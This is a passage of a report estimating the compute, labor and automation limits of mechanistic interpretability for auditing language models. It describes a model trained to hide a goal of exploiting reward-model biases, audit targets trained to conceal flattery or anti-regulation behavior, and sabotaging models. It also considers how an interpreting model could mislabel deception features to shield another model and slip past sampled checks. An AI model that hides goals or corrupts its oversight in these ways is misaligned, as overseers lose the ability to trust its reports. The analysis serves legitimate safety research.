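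This finding and the one from the GPT-4 family can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Gao and colleagues measured how much of every activation a dictionary reproduces, whereas *SAIF* needed only a few latents for particular instructions. A model that follows instructions better may represent them more distinctly, so a small dictionary can capture them even if it misses more of everything else. The comparison in *SAIF* is informal and covers three models, so it shows only that a given feature isn't always harder to find in a larger model.

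Larger models may also be better at explaining themselves. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small adapters that let a model describe what one of its own activations represents. It tested four Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and scored each description by whether it led back to the right topic. To account for larger models being more capable in general, it also had each model describe the same topics directly without naming them. Scores on the direct task leveled off at an intermediate size, but the descriptions of activations kept improving, so the larger models revealed more of what they represented. Without the adapters, the method hardly worked at any size.

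Identifying what an activation is about is much easier than explaining how the model uses it. Still, if the interpreter improves along with the model being interpreted, growth in models increases the ability to explain them as well as the need to.

Madsen and colleagues also reported that interpretability improved with scale, but they had trained their models to use labeled concepts, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

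### Experts, agents and long transcripts

Parameter count has become a poor guide to the cost of a dictionary, because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In each layer of such a model, a router picks a few of the many blocks to process a token, so DeepSeek R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. R1 has 25 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, but its activations contain 7,168 numbers, only a third more than Gemma's.

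The compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the width of the model's activations. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a dictionary with a million latents for each of the model's 61 layers, on 8 billion tokens, would take about 1.3 percent of that, compared with 1.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 50 percent more parameters than R1, but its activations are the same width.

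A million latents may cover less of R1 than of Gemma, because the additional experts presumably store more knowledge. Circuit tracing could be affected even more, because a transcoder has to imitate what a layer computes, and most layers in R1 select from 256 experts for every token.

The work of tracing circuits grows much faster with transcript length than with parameter count. An attribution graph includes only latents active on a given prompt, which avoids the trillions of possible connections in a full dictionary. But every additional token adds more active latents. Suppose a model has 62 layers, with 100 active latents per layer for each token. A 20-token prompt then involves 124,000 active latents, and a 100,000-token transcript involves 620 million. The number of possible pairs grows 25 million-fold. If the prompt stays the same and the model gets ten times as many parameters, with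 depth and width growing in proportion, the number of pairs grows less than fivefold.

The published graphs are near the short end of this range. When Anthropic announced them in March 2025, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind prompts of only tens of words. Both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before anyone could apply it to reasoning thousands of words long. Current agents go well beyond that, since they read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over tasks that would take a person many hours.

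The transcript of a long task is also harder to explain than a short prompt, because the model or its tools wrote much of the text. An attribution graph explains why the model produced one token, given the text before it. If an agent deletes a file because it noted 50,000 tokens earlier that the file was a duplicate, explaining the deletion only leads back to the note, and an investigator then has to explain why the agent wrote the note.

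On the other hand, the note is in plain language, so anyone can read it. Written reasoning could therefore make an agent easier to follow than an older model that answered at once. But Madsen and colleagues observe that such reasoning may be plausible yet unconnected to the computation that produced the answer.

Investigators can also study only the few moments when the agent changed course, instead of graphing the whole transcript. The work then depends more on the number of important decisions than on the number of tokens. But someone first has to recognize those moments, and a decision that looked routine in the text would be easy to miss.

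## How many hours of human work does one explanation take?

Published figures range from a few hours for one short prompt to many months for one behavior, and some of the best-known studies give no figure. Even at a few hours each, explaining a million circuits would take one person about 1,500 working years. Answering a particular safety question may require explaining only a handful of circuits, but investigators often can't tell in advance which ones.

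### Where the hours go

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains each step of analyzing how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, so this analysis makes a good example. The model answers "Austin", and the researchers began by asking whether it works out "Texas" on the way or has memorized the answer from its training text.

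Tracing influences is mostly automated. The researchers first trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. To draw the attribution graph for a prompt, their software calculates the influences among the active features, then drops the features that contribute little. The graph also contains error nodes that nobody can interpret, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

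The manual work begins when an analyst reads texts that activate each remaining feature and names the feature. This takes judgment, because features rarely fit the task exactly. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph activates on text about law and government in the state, and the analyst has to decide that only the "Texas" part matters here. Many other features have an obvious role but explain little. In arithmetic prompts, for example, many activate simply because the text is about numbers. The analyst then sorts related features into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes this grouping as time-intensive.

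The diagram is only a hypothesis, because it describes the transcoder's imitation of the model. To test it, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the model itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. To find the features for California, they analyzed a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they replaced the "Texas" features with these, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. But the diagram also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

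Finally, someone has to make the result understandable to others. Lindsey and colleagues did not find the raw graphs particularly useful on their own, so they built an interactive viewer, which takes some time to learn, and drew simplified diagrams that leave out much of what the graphs contain. Readers need time too, as Segerie's estimate of a three-hour video for the "Mary" circuit suggests.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives a figure of a few hours per short prompt. This roughly fits an estimate of about two hours for an experienced analyst, which the forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites from a podcast. The post's author spent several days on the Dallas graph alone, printing out activations and annotating them by hand. Practice and good tools may therefore make a large difference.

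These estimates don't include the time spent building the transcoder and the viewer, which researchers can spread over many prompts. They also don't include failed attempts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, one satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. The true figure is probably lower, since an analyst can abandon a hopeless graph early. But even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

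### From a prompt to a behavior

An explanation of one output on one prompt covers much less than an explanation of a behavior. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the plans, and settling this would take many more graphs.

Older studies of circuits tried to explain a whole behavior at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a single explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores the correct name, here "Mary", above the other name in 99.3 percent of such cases. The researchers concentrated on the model's 144 attention heads, the parts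 of an attention layer that copy information from one word to another.

The researchers worked backward from the answer. First they replaced the signal that a head sends directly to the output with the signal it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered. Next they looked for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the start of the sentence. At each stage they studied which words the heads attend to, guessed what the heads do and designed experiments to check the guess. In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the final heads from attending to "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name.

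Then they switched off all the final heads to check that they hadn't overlooked any. The preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. Tracing had not revealed these backup heads, since they don't normally copy the name. The researchers had to find and study eight more heads, which don't all behave the same way.

The finished circuit has 26 heads and by itself preserves 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues also tested whether anything was missing by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model:

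gap = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average difference between the scores for the two names, C is the circuit, M is the full model and K is the set of heads removed. If the circuit is complete, the gap should be small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The gap stayed small when the researchers chose K at random or removed one whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, it reached 3.09, while F is only 3.56 for the intact model. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

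The researchers also left the layers between the attention layers unexplained and skipped some checks for lack of time. They don't report how many hours the study took. Work on the task has continued. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails at the task, about a fifth of the total by its measure.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied similar methods to Chinchilla, which has about 600 times as many parameters. They studied how the model, once it has the right answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter (A, B, C or D). They did not study how it knows the answer.

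Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 layers that process each token separately. In multiple-choice questions, 45 of these components accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect favoring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the question the activations came from. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

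It was harder to work out how these heads recognize the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce the relevant signals to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". When they tested this by changing the punctuation of the questions, it made no significant difference. But when they replaced A to D with random letters, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the effect on the model's performance. The explanation was therefore partly right, but the signals also seem to depend on the particular letters. The researchers had still not found most of the circuit before the final components.

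Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" but don't say how many hours it took. Nanda, a co-author, calls the study a "many month manual slog" in a forum post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* He writes that the standard techniques basically kept working at this size, although the infrastructure was painful to build, and he guesses that circuits are messy in models of any size. If he is right, the labor per circuit may not grow much as models get larger. The two studies can't confirm this, because one gives no duration and the other explains only the last part of its circuit.

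OpenAI's figure of about one researcher-day per circuit is far lower, but it comes from weight-sparse models that the researchers designed to be readable.

Investigators can also look for one particular problem without explaining the rest of the model. Some teams in the auditing exercise found a planted flaw this way. Amodei doesn't say how long they took, how many teams failed, or whether the successful teams could have managed without interpretability tools, so we can't estimate the hours per flaw from his account.

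| Work | Human effort reported | What it explained | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues | No hours given | How 26 heads choose between two names, with 87% of the preference preserved | The layers between the attention layers, and large gaps in the hardest completeness test |
| Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues | "Many month manual slog", according to Nanda | The 45 components that act most directly on the answer letter | Most of the earlier circuit, and behavior with unfamiliar letters |
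| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues | A few hours per short prompt | Part of the computation, for about a quarter of prompts tried | Most mechanisms even in successful cases |
| Auditing exercise, Amodei | No hours given | A planted flaw, which several teams found | The rest of the model |

### A million circuits and fifty analysts

Suppose researchers had to explain one million circuits, the low end of the millions that Amodei expects, and each took three hours. The work would take 3 million hours, or 1,500 working years of 2,000 hours each. If failed attempts raised the time to 12 hours per circuit, it would take 6,000 working years.

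Anthropic's most recent estimate, in *Circuits Updates* (2024), was that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability in April of that year, 17 of them at Anthropic. Anthropic said its team had 18 members by June. At three hours each, a million circuits would take those 18 people 83 years, or 30 years if all 50 worked on them.

Models are replaced before a team could explain all of their circuits. Nine months is a typical interval between a model's release and the published work on it, and in that time 50 people can work 75,000 hours. At three hours per circuit, they could explain 25,000 circuits, or 2.5 percent of a model with a million. Allowing for failures lowers this to about 0.6 percent.

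The field has grown since 2024, though these sources don't give a later total. Anthropic's team hired ten people during 2023, and by mid-2024 it was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists 27 authors, although some may have worked mainly on other things. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has published joint work on circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Anthropic (2025) also released its tracing software, so people outside the large developers can draw attribution graphs for popular open models. They include students and independent researchers, who would probably be missing from a count of full-time jobs.

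But this conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number of researchers. A field of 500 people, ten times the 2024 estimate, would still need three years to explain a million circuits, or 12 years with the allowance for failures, even if they did nothing else. Many researchers in the field also build software, train dictionaries or develop new methods.

At an assumed cost of $400,000 per researcher per year, 1,500 working years would come to $600 million. A large AI developer could conceivably pay that, but it would probably find it harder to hire and train hundreds of specialists before its next model made part of their work obsolete. Amodei has urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability and neuroscientists to move into the field, and he writes that Anthropic is investing in interpretability startups. These efforts could multiply the number of analysts several times,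 but a purely manual approach would need many more than that to explain each model before its successor arrives.

### Why the total may be too high

Circuits share many of their parts, so multiplying the number of circuits by the hours each one takes counts some of the work more than once. After analyzing the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that the Oakland graph had the same structure, with California in place of Texas. They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features in very different contexts. Features for familiar people and things switch off the model's general mechanism for declining to answer, so someone who understands that mechanism doesn't have to work it out again for every name.

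Explaining similar circuits as a family could save a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million circuits fall into 10,000 families of 100. The first member of each family takes three hours to explain, and each of the others takes ten minutes to check. One family then takes 19.5 hours instead of 300, and the whole model takes about 100 working years instead of 1,500, or about two years for a team of fifty.

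It is unclear how much of this saving analysts could achieve. Similar circuits don't always look similar, because a dictionary may represent one concept with different features on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the reuse they can identify as a lower limit. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and reuse an explanation that doesn't apply. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found induction heads, which researchers already knew as a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. In the "Mary" circuit, these heads help to signal where "John" first appeared. An analyst who assumed they were doing their usual job would have misunderstood the circuit. Ten minutes may be too short to rule out this mistake.

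Circuits also differ in importance, and some, such as one that puts a comma after "however", don't merit three hours of work. An audit may need only a handful of circuits. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. The model tended not to reveal its goal when asked directly, but its activations contained features for these biases.

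The researchers drew graphs for three examples of the behavior. In one, the model had written a one-line poem and was about to add a rhyme about writing it. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 percent to 12 percent. In another, the model ended a list of law schools by telling the user to vote or to call 911 after witnessing a crime. Suppression reduced the share of answers about voting from 56 percent to zero and the share mentioning 911 from 42 percent to 6 percent.

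The third example, in which the model named "chocolate" as the best ingredient to put in a soup, was less clear-cut. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently linked to chocolate, had more influence. Still, the three graphs revealed a good deal about the goal. They also suggested a way to look for other ingrained tendencies, because the bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

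An investigation that uses three graphs, at 12 hours per graph, would take less than one working week. A hundred such investigations would take about two working years, a small part of the labor the field can supply. If investigators could always pick the right circuits, human labor would hardly limit this use of interpretability.

### Knowing which circuits matter

The researchers in the hidden-goal study had a great advantage because their company had planted the goal. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal or what it might concern. An auditor might choose which circuits to study by their apparent importance, but researchers have been poor at guessing what they will find. Lindsey and colleagues expected to show that Claude improvises its rhymes, but they found that it plans them ahead. They were also surprised that the model declines to answer by default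 and that familiar names override this, because it could instead have been responding to unfamiliar names.

These surprises are a reason to study circuits, since other methods might never have led anyone to ask the right questions. But they also make it less likely that researchers can save labor by skipping circuits that seem unimportant. Studying how the model writes a rhyming couplet showed that it can choose a goal and work toward it without saying so, which is relevant to deception. An auditor with limited time might well have skipped this task because it looks harmless.

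Auditors also can't reliably choose which circuits to study by how often they are active. A circuit that runs in every conversation may only keep the grammar correct, and a dangerous one might run once in a million conversations. Auditors can start from behavior that looked suspicious in tests, but this doesn't help if the model behaves well in all of them.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss some of the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem should change an auditor's opinion only a little. For example, if an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the investigation would detect such a goal a quarter of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7 percent. If the investigation would detect such a goal 90 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to 1.1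 percent. Raising the detection rate that much may require examining far more circuits, most of which will turn out to be harmless.

Manual analysis is therefore much more practical after something has gone wrong. When a model has deleted a user's files or lied about a test, investigators know which output to explain, and the answer is worth several days of work. Before release, they would have to search thousands of candidate outputs for the few worth that much work, which takes people longer than developers usually wait.

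## How much of the analysts' work can AI systems take over?

AI systems can label features for at most a few cents each, and an algorithm can find a circuit in a small model once a person has chosen the behavior to explain. AI systems are less reliable at working out what the circuit does, and they miss many of the problems that researchers plant in a model when they audit the whole model on their own. Automation saves a lot of labor, but it produces far more explanations than people can check one by one.

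### Labeling features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. It then receives only the explanation and a passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so no person has to judge whether it sounds right. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the explanation was no help.

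OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 (about 0.3 percent) scored 0.8 or more. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method worked poorly on larger models, and GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did. Part of the problem was the decision to explain neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels for the latents of sparse autoencoders score much higher than labels for neurons.

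Simulation is also expensive, because a model must make a prediction for every token. The research group EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads the label and several passages, then identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that applying its method to 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Meta's Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

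Paulo and colleagues calculated the cost of a more thorough check, with 100 passages per latent. Their figures appear below, along with the actual cost reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), about $50 for 540 latents.

| Task | Per latent | Per million | Per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 cents | $200 | $200,000 |
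| Detection, Llama 70B | 0.6 cents | $5,900 | $5.9 million |
| Fuzzing, Llama 70B | 0.7 cents | $6,800 | $6.8 million |
| Simulation, cheaper version, Llama 70B | 3.6 cents | $36,000 | $36 million |
| Simulation token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 | $2.2 million | $2.2 billion |
| Actual bill, labels and scores together | 9 cents | $93,000 | $93 million |

The $200 looks low, because showing the model 40 examples for each label would cost about $440 per million latents at the price per token implied by the scoring figures. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of checking, which also made up $45 of the $50 bill.

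Human labeling would cost far more than automated labeling. If a person needed five minutes per latent, labeling a million latents would take 42 working years, or about $17 million at $400,000 a year. Automated labeling also costs much less than producing the latents. Training a dictionary with a billion latents for one layer of Gemma 3 27B would take at least 20 times the model's own training compute, or around $80 million if an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and the software uses no sparse kernels. Automated labels for a billion latents, checked by both detection and fuzzing, would cost about $13 million.

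Labeling rare features requires more text. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15 percent never fired on their sample of ten million tokens. Collecting 40 examples of a latent that fires once in a billion tokens would mean running the model on about 40 billion tokens. But a single run supplies examples for all the latents, so the extra text adds little to the cost of each.

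Some latents are also hard to label this way. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Such a latent is easier to explain by strengthening it and reading what the model writes. They suggest this approach may scale better to larger models, because explaining what activates a latent means retracing the computation that leads up to it, which may be very complicated in a highly capable model.

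### Finding circuits and explaining them

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the kind of search that Wang and colleagues had carried out by hand for the "Mary" circuit. One of their examples is the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. A person still has to pick this behavior, write prompts that bring it out and similar prompts that don't, and decide whether to divide the model into attention heads, neurons or other parts. The algorithm, called ACDC, then does the following:

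1. It starts at the model's output and takes one of the connections leading into it.
2. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a prompt that lacks the behavior.
3. It measures how far this moves the predictions away from those of the intact model. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it deletes the connection for good, and otherwise it puts the connection back.
4. It repeats this for every other connection into the same part, then works backward through the parts that come before.

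If G is the full model and H is what remains of it at some point in the search, ACDC deletes a connection when

D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

where D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and τ is the threshold. For the sentence about the war, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the result included all five types of component in their circuit.

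ACDC is sensitive to the threshold, the choice of prompts and the performance metric. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. The "Mary" circuit contains several such heads, and ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds. Testing connections one at a time is impractical between large dictionaries. After ACDC finishes, a person still has to explain what the surviving components do.

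In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave that last job to AI agents. The agents worked on 84 tiny transformers that carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so their explanations could be compared with a correct answer. For each component, the agent writes code to observe it, guesses its role and predicts how interfering with it will change the result. The agent then runs the experiment and makes a new guess if the prediction fails.

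An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified components most accurately, putting 79 percent of them in the right one of five broad categories. Always choosing the most common category would have gotten 44 percent right. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the overall task for 83 percent of the circuits, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 out of 1. These circuits have two components on average, while the "Mary" circuit has 26 heads. On a more realistic circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, the Claude agent explained eight of ten components correctly.

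The stronger agents usually started from a sensible guess and went wrong when they tested it. Some planned tests that did not settle the question, and others could not get their code to run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests of the four models, but nearly half of its attempts to run code ended in an error.

Letting an AI system choose its own experiments doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, let Claude Opus 4.1 do so on six circuits that people had already explained. The model used its tools 6,382 times, or about 14 times per component, but its explanations matched the published ones only about as well as when it was given a fixed set of results to explain in one go.

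### Whole investigations

In an audit, nobody tells the agent which behavior to explain. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes an agent that can talk to a model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on an auditing game that four teams of researchers had played earlier. It succeeded in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel attempts. The paper also describes an agent that looks for worrying behavior by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had planted.

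*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that compares agents with and without interpretability tools. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained not to admit it. An agent investigates a model and succeeds if one of up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior is right. The study tried each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. At a week per audit, the same work would have taken one person over 230 working years.

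An agent that could only converse with the model succeeded in about 37 percent of its audits. The best tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts and showed the agent all the replies, which raised the success rate above 50 percent. Interpretability tools, by contrast, had mixed results and helped mainly with the easier models. Activation oracles were the best of these. In one group of models, they beat conversation alone on eight of the 14 behaviors, and for opposition to AI regulation they raised the success rate from 0 to 88 percent. Sparse autoencoders helped less, though in one case the features that were most active on ordinary prompts included "AI governance and oversight", which led the agent directly to the answer.

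When the researchers examined the tools' output separately, some tools clearly revealed the hidden behavior but still helped the agents little. Agents often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behavior and mistook it for an accident. Some of these failures came from poor work habits, which better instructions or more capable models could fix. The low scores of interpretability tools in *AuditBench* are therefore partly due to how the agents used them.

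Results on behavior that nobody planted are harder to dismiss. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents collect odd behavior from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred in 30 responses. Other agents had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior, and their predictions were scored against these measurements. Agents that could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than those that only read the transcript.

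The tools usually detected both the behavior and its suspected cause, but these were mostly visible in the transcript anyway. The tools' output hardly ever showed whether the suspected cause had led to the behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found that natural language autoencoders helped agents audit a deliberately misaligned model. The most likely reason for the difference is that a hidden goal may not be visible in any one transcript, so a tool can add more. Karvonen and colleagues likewise allow that tools might add more for sophisticated behavior such as fooling a grader, which they did not test, but they don't find their result encouraging for such cases.

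People still make a large difference to audits. When Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that sabotaged its work without trying to hide it, a human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three, while the agent alone found one.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported in August 2026 that Claude had trained other models, without human help, to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. This success has little bearing on interpretability, because an agent can do such training without explaining anything inside a model. It can also tell from the benchmark score whether its last idea worked, while an agent trying to explain a circuit seldom has such a score.

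### Checking the results

Automated test scores help show how far people can trust a label, but a label can score well and still produce many false alarms. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found a correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't, but a typical latent is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages. Suppose a label correctly picks out 90 of the first hundred and wrongly picks out one of the second, for a score of 94.5 percent. Among a million ordinary passages, only about 100 activate the latent. The label would pick out 90 of these and about 10,000 others, so it would be wrong about 99 percent of the passages it selects. The latent for "don't stop" that was labeled simply "stop" has the same problem.

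A better test would use passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it passes this test and also distinguishes its latent from similar ones. A person or a model has to find these passages, which adds to the cost. Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to measure false alarms with GPT-4 as the simulator. EleutherAI tried a cheaper method, asking a model to write ten passages that fit a label. For a significant fraction of labels, the passages did not activate the latent.

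Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a more basic problem that Heap and colleagues found by applying sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. In several settings, the latents had about the same average interpretability scores as latents from trained networks. A random network has learned nothing, so these scores alone aren't enough to establish that a label describes something the model learned. Some of the pattern in the latents presumably comes from the text itself, since even a random network responds differently to different words.

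Explanations of circuits are even harder to check, because the published answers may be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues' agent failed to confirm this, they checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. On another task, the agent showed signs of having memorized the published answer. Agreement with published answers can therefore understate or overstate how well an agent analyzes circuits.

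If people have to check every explanation, the time this takes limits how much automation can speed up the work. Suppose that explaining a circuit takes an analyst three hours, and that an agent can do everything except a final 18-minute check. Even if the agent works instantly, each analyst gets through only ten times as many circuits. Fifty analysts could then cover 250,000 circuits in nine months instead of 25,000, which is still only a quarter of the circuits in a model that has a million.

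Checking a random sample takes far less time than checking every label. At ten minutes per label, people can examine 1,000 labels out of a million in 167 hours. If they find 50 mistakes, the true error rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 5 percent. That estimate is good enough for comparing two dictionaries or two labeling methods. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to rely on one particular label, because around 50,000 labels are wrong and the auditor can't tell from the sample which ones.

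### Can the interpreting model be trusted?

Sampling catches mislabeled features only if there are enough of them. An interpreting model would need to mislabel very few features to protect another model or a copy of itself. If it gave harmless labels to 100 features related to deception, out of a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10 percent chance of including even one of them. Even if current models wouldn't do this, the doubts that lead people to inspect a model apply equally to the model doing the interpreting.

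Language models that grade explanations may also favor ones they wrote themselves, so Khan and colleagues used two models as judges and kept the lower score.

One precaution is to use an older or weaker model, which people have had longer to study and which may be less able to deceive them. For labeling, this sacrifices surprisingly little quality. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored hardly better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a person's, although the team had not tuned its prompts for Claude. However, an older model may not recognize a concept that only the newest models have. In 2023, OpenAI raised the related worry that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for.

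Another precaution is to rely on measurements instead of opinions, such as whether a latent fires on a new passage or whether the subject model's output changes when somebody deletes a connection. A dishonest interpreter can't alter the results if it neither chooses nor runs the tests. These measurements protect against false claims better than against omissions, since they can't reveal a feature that the interpreter left out.

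Optimists reply that the supply of analysts grows as frontier models improve, because every stronger model is also a stronger analyst. OpenAI made this argument for its neuron study, writing that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development". As evidence, it reported that explanations scored higher on average when a more capable model wrote them. If that continues, a developer's newest model would be its best analyst as soon as training finished, and the third premise of the argument from cost, that supply grows more slowly than need, may be false for labor.

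The evidence since 2023 supports this only in part. AI-written labels used to be worse than human ones and are now about as good, at a tiny fraction of the price. But OpenAI found that its method did worse on larger subject models, so a better interpreter may only offset the added difficulty of interpreting a larger model. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, which is far stronger than any model from 2023, did no better with interpretability tools than without them.

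How much of the work AI systems can take over depends largely on whether a machine can also check the results. In the prompt-editing experiments it could, because each claim about a cause led to a prediction that an agent tested without human involvement, by running the model up to 450 times. Stronger models can expand this kind of work as fast as a developer is willing to pay for computing. No single experiment of this kind can test the claim that a model has no hidden goal, and more capable agents will not by themselves change that.

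## What has to be redone when a new model version appears?

How much has to be redone depends mainly on how the developer made the new version. If the developer trained an existing model a little further, most features and circuits seem to survive, and researchers may be able to update a dictionary of features with less than a hundredth of the original training. If the developer trained a new model from scratch, researchers can reuse their software, labeled examples and ideas about mechanisms, but they have to relearn much of the dictionary and find each circuit again. In both cases they have to repeat the search for hidden dangers.

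### A new leader every seven weeks

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, while the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher at all, even within the margin of error, so counting only clear improvements would lengthen some leads.

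A single developer can release models almost as fast. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) lists eleven launch dates for new models between February 5 and October 7, and a twelfth launch followed on November 9, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. On average, that is about one launch every 25 days. Some of these models differ in size and price and don't replace each other, but within the Opus line, Anthropic launched a new version every six to ten weeks: 4.6 in February, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September.

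A model that has lost the lead may still have many users, so findings about it can stay useful for longer than seven weeks, though not for very long. In January 2026 Anthropic removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from the models users can choose in its apps, about eight months after releasing Opus 4 and five months after releasing Opus 4.1. Several of the results since 2024 appeared nine months after the release of the model they studied. Research on Opus 4 with the same delay would have come too late for users of the apps.

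The computing can be done faster than this. By the earlier estimates, a thousand H100 chips could train a dictionary with a million latents for every layer of Gemma 3 27B in about a day, and for every layer of DeepSeek R1 in slightly longer. The human work is much slower. In seven weeks, fifty analysts working at the earlier rate could explain less than half a percent of the circuits in a model that has a million, and they would never get much further if they had to start again with every release.

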